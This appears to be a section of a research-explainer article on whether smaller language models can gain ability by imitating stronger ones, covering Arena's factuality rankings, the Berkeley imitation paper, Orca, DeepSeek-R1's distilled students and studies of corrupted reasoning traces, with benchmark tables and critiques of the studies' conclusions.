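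On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced rankings that take accuracy into account (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). It counts a claim as accurate if credible sources on the internet support it. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to the factuality labels and the votes. The labels have a default weight of 25 percent. Arena expects this to keep both inaccurate models and accurate but unhelpful ones from reaching the top.

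Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that users must select the factuality ranking from a list of corrections, so the standard ranking still depends on user preference. Two weeks later, Arena added automatic rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Those models may reproduce any bias toward style in the votes.

Even with factuality switched on, the combined score doesn't show how often people voted for the less accurate answer. Measuring that requires comparing the votes with the labels in each battle. The text battles contained about ten labelled claims each, far more than most visitors are likely to look up before voting.

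## Later models trained on stronger models' answers

The Berkeley paper also claimed that imitation could not give a weak model the abilities of a strong one. That claim doesn't depend on whether style misled the raters, and much of the later evidence on it comes from tests with known answers.

### The claim and its revision

Gudibande and colleagues called imitation "a false promise" in their May 2023 preprint. They argued that, with the methods of the time, open models could match closed ones only by using better base models or "an unwieldy amount of imitation data". The 2024 conference version kept the phrase in its title but softened the abstract, where they wrote that imitation helps models follow instructions and avoid toxic output but falls short of its full promise in many ways, and that the gap can't be bridged "merely by adding more imitation data".

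The new abstract is milder about imitation in general but no longer presents a huge dataset as a way to close the gap. In the body of both versions, however, the team wrote that matching ChatGPT from a base model like LLaMA-13B would take a very large and varied dataset, much closer in size to the original training data. The team did not know whether this was feasible or worth the effort.

The team also did not rule out several other approaches. Developers could use the teacher model for reinforcement learning, for example by having it judge the student's attempts, or collect data more cleverly, for instance through active learning, which selects the examples the model is likely to learn most from. With a stronger base model, the student would start closer to the teacher. The team expected that one group could easily copy the behaviour of another group's model if their base models were equally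 good.

The paper's evidence against imitation comes from fairly weak base models trained on a modest number of ordinary chat answers. Later developers used different base models and different kinds of answers.

### Orca and step-by-step explanations

Orca, released in 2023, was an early attempt to improve the answers used for training. Its developers trained it on step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 and reported gains on reasoning tests and in ratings by GPT-4. For a word problem, an explanation gives the model the intermediate steps to copy as well as the result.

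*TraceForge* (2026) places Orca among several efforts to train models on a teacher's reasoning. Another method, Distilling Step-by-Step, used the teacher's explanations to train small models for particular tasks. By 2025, developers were using much longer explanations from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning produced this behaviour. DeepSeek rewarded its large base model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, without showing it how to reason. This training produced R1-Zero and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1, which had additional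 training to make its output more readable and useful, scored 79.8 percent.

DeepSeek then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores on targeted tests for four of these models, R1, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
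|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests but trailed it by 16 points each in science and programming. This resembles the Berkeley team's results with targeted imitation. DeepSeek's claim that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had outperformed the best closed models was true only in maths and only against models that did not produce long reasoning traces.

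Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared all six students with instruction-tuned versions of the same or closely related models. The scores of these versions are only approximate "before" scores, because DeepSeek did not necessarily start from them. But these versions could already follow instructions, so any gain is unlikely to come only from learning to do so. The scores are average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic, logic and common-sense questions, on which R1 averaged 97.2 percent.

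| Student | Instruction-tuned counterpart | After training on R1's samples | Gap to R1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 69.3 | 77.7 | 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3 | 89.2 | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 81.9 | 86.6 | 31% |
| Qwen 14B | 92.2 | 94.6 | 48% |
| Qwen 32B | 94.0 | 95.5 | 47% |
| Llama 70B | 95.3 | 96.4 | 58% |

All six students improved on average, but not on every kind of question. More than half of the 1.5B model's gain came from 32 syllogisms, on which its score rose from 50 to 81 percent. Three of the six students scored lower than their counterparts on common-sense questions about causes. The remaining gap for the largest models was so small that the percentages in the last column mean little.

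DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. A version trained on R1's samples instead scored 72.6 percent, and it also did better in science and programming. For a model of this size, the "shortcut" that the Berkeley team had warned against worked better than reinforcement learning. But it required a stronger teacher model, and DeepSeek concluded that further progress might require better base models and more reinforcement learning.

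R1-Zero did well on tests but poorly in ratings, the reverse of the Berkeley imitation models. It nearly matched R1 on AIME and beat it on the science test, 75.8 to 71.5, but its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.7 percent, against R1's 87.6. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Style does not explain the whole gap, since R1-Zero was also much worse at following explicit instructions, but a ranking by AlpacaEval's judge would not have reflected its ability in maths and science.

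### What a few thousand traces can do

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), another group, mostly at Berkeley, made a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. They trained one copy on 7,000 samples from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, and another on 17,000 samples from R1.

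| Test | Before | After 7,000 QwQ samples | QwQ (teacher) | After 17,000 R1 samples | OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 44.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.9 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 57.0 | 59.1 |

With 7,000 samples, the student closed between 54 and 100 percent of the gap to QwQ on four of the tests and scored slightly higher than QwQ on the fifth, AMC 2023. LLaMA-13B, trained on ShareGPT conversations in 2023, had closed at most about a fifth of the gap to ChatGPT in maths and code.

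The AIME scores come from only 30 problems, so each has a standard error of about 7 to 9 points. The rise from 16.7 to 56.7 percent, or 12 more correct answers, is far too large to attribute to luck, but the 12-point lead over o1-preview could easily be due to chance. The gains on MATH-500 (6 points) and OlympiadBench (almost 13 points) are smaller but measured more precisely.

These results do not contradict the Berkeley experiment, because the conditions were different. The student was a much stronger model than LLaMA-13B, and its teacher, QwQ, was the same size and came from the same family. The researchers also trained and tested the student on the same kinds of difficult maths and coding problems. This would have been called targeted imitation in 2023, though the target was much broader than short factual questions. The results don't show that the student learned other subjects.

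Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested imitation between models with the same base. They trained a small Qwen maths model, the student, on correct answers from a version of it that had been improved by reinforcement learning. The student's score on MATH-500 rose from 62.6 to 74.2 percent, nearly matching the teacher's 74.8. When they trained it on its own correct answers instead, it reached only 63.4. This fits the Berkeley team's prediction that imitation is easy between equal base models, and the student became more accurate as well as picking up the teacher's way of answering.

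### Form and content in reasoning traces

A student model could learn to look as if it is reasoning without reasoning any better. To find out what matters in a trace, Li and co-authors took 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ, damaged them in different ways, and trained a separate model on each altered set. The averages cover the four maths tests above.

| Training traces | Average score | Share of the normal gain kept |
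|---|---|---|
| No training on traces | 56.7 | – |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 67 percent of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
| 67 percent of steps deleted | 53.5 | −33% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect, but the second claim is too strong. The loss of 3.2 points is a third of what the training had added. It may also be noise, since two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems and the average has a standard error of about 3 points. Removing 20 percent of the reasoning words even appeared to do more harm than removing half of them. When the researchers replaced every digit, the average fell to 2.7 percent, so content clearly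 matters at some point.

The damage from shuffled or deleted steps is much easier to distinguish from noise. The model trained on traces with two-thirds of their steps missing used 45 times as many reasoning words as before and wrote nine times as much, yet it solved fewer problems. Like the Berkeley imitation models, it had copied the look of its teacher's answers without gaining the ability. The models trained on intact traces learned a more useful kind of structure than the lists and confident tone that the Berkeley models copied, because the order of steps is part of how to solve a problem.

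*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in a distilled model's solutions but almost absent from those of a model trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model may change direction more readily when an approach fails, as the paper suggests, but the words themselves probably don't cause the improvement, since Li's model did nearly as well without them. In Kim's experiment, the better teacher's answers were no longer than the original model's and contained fewer such words.

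#### Solving new problems

Kim and colleagues also asked whether a student learns to solve problems that were previously out of its reach, or just solves familiar ones more reliably. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Kim and co-authors call a model's average success rate "accuracy" when it gets one attempt and "capability" when it gets many. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

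To build a student that should learn only reasoning patterns, researchers had a 1.5B Qwen maths model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 256 times and dropped the problems it never solved. They trained it on QwQ's correct solutions to the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 percent, but the original model caught up when given enough attempts. The student never solved seven of the 18 problems that the original had solved in only one to four of 256 attempts.

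DeepSeek's own 1.5B student did better. Given 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, it solved 70.0 percent of the problems at least once. The original model solved 56.7 percent, and doubling its attempts to 512 did not raise that figure. Kim and colleagues concluded that imitation extends a model's capability only when the teacher's answers contain new knowledge.

The experiment is less decisive than that conclusion suggests. DeepSeek's student model was trained on 800,000 samples from a different teacher, while the comparison model had at most 30,000, so the amount of training data could explain some of the difference. The gap on AIME 2025 is also only four problems out of 30. But the result suggests that large-scale imitation can add abilities in one field, which the Berkeley team had considered possible but could not test.

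#### Longer reasoning and wasted effort

Students do copy some habits without learning when to use them. Hu and co-authors compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to solve the same problems. R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for their instruction-tuned counterparts. The researchers estimated that the students used about 2.4 times as many tokens for each correct answer as their counterparts, whatever the difficulty.

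Every student in Hu and colleagues' accuracy table answered more questions correctly than its counterpart, which contradicts their description of the students as a "Cargo Cult" that only mimics length. Human solving time is also just one standard for how a model should divide its effort. The students seem to have learned to solve more problems but not to save effort on the easy ones.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports a more serious failure in small student models, which sometimes repeated themselves or kept reconsidering and never gave an answer. *ReJump* (2025) found that students picked up their teachers' habit of exploring and checking. This could lower their scores on MATH-500 but helped on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. Both findings are consistent with the students' overall gains, because the same habit can help on hard problems but waste effort or cause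 errors on easy ones.

### Disputes over distillation

DeepSeek released R1's weights, so other developers could generate as many reasoning traces as they could afford. Some closed models show only the final answer, which makes them harder to imitate, but *TraceForge* describes attempts to work around the missing reasoning. One method, Trace Inversion, generates a new trace to go with the teacher's answer. Students trained on these traces did better than those trained on answers alone, and in some settings better than those trained on the original traces, though their coding results were weaker. Other researchers recovered protected reasoning by moving encrypted blocks from one model to another.

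In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation a moderate concern for companies, and noted that defences against it often degraded the protected model too much to be practical. In 2026, American laboratories accused other developers of distilling their models on a large scale. These accusations concern how the developers obtained the answers and whether they had permission. Even if the accusations are true, the number of answers collected does not show how much those answers improved the developers' models. Measuring that would require training the same base model with and without the answers and testing both versions.

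DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning works on a model that has never seen another model's reasoning traces. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard instruction-tuned version. This shows that a model can improve its reasoning without a stronger teacher's traces, but it leaves open what the much larger base model behind R1 had seen in its original training.

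### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. A lag that short would be hard to explain if open developers had been unable to improve on their 2023 models. But it does not show how much imitation contributed, because open developers also built stronger base models and used reinforcement learning themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1.
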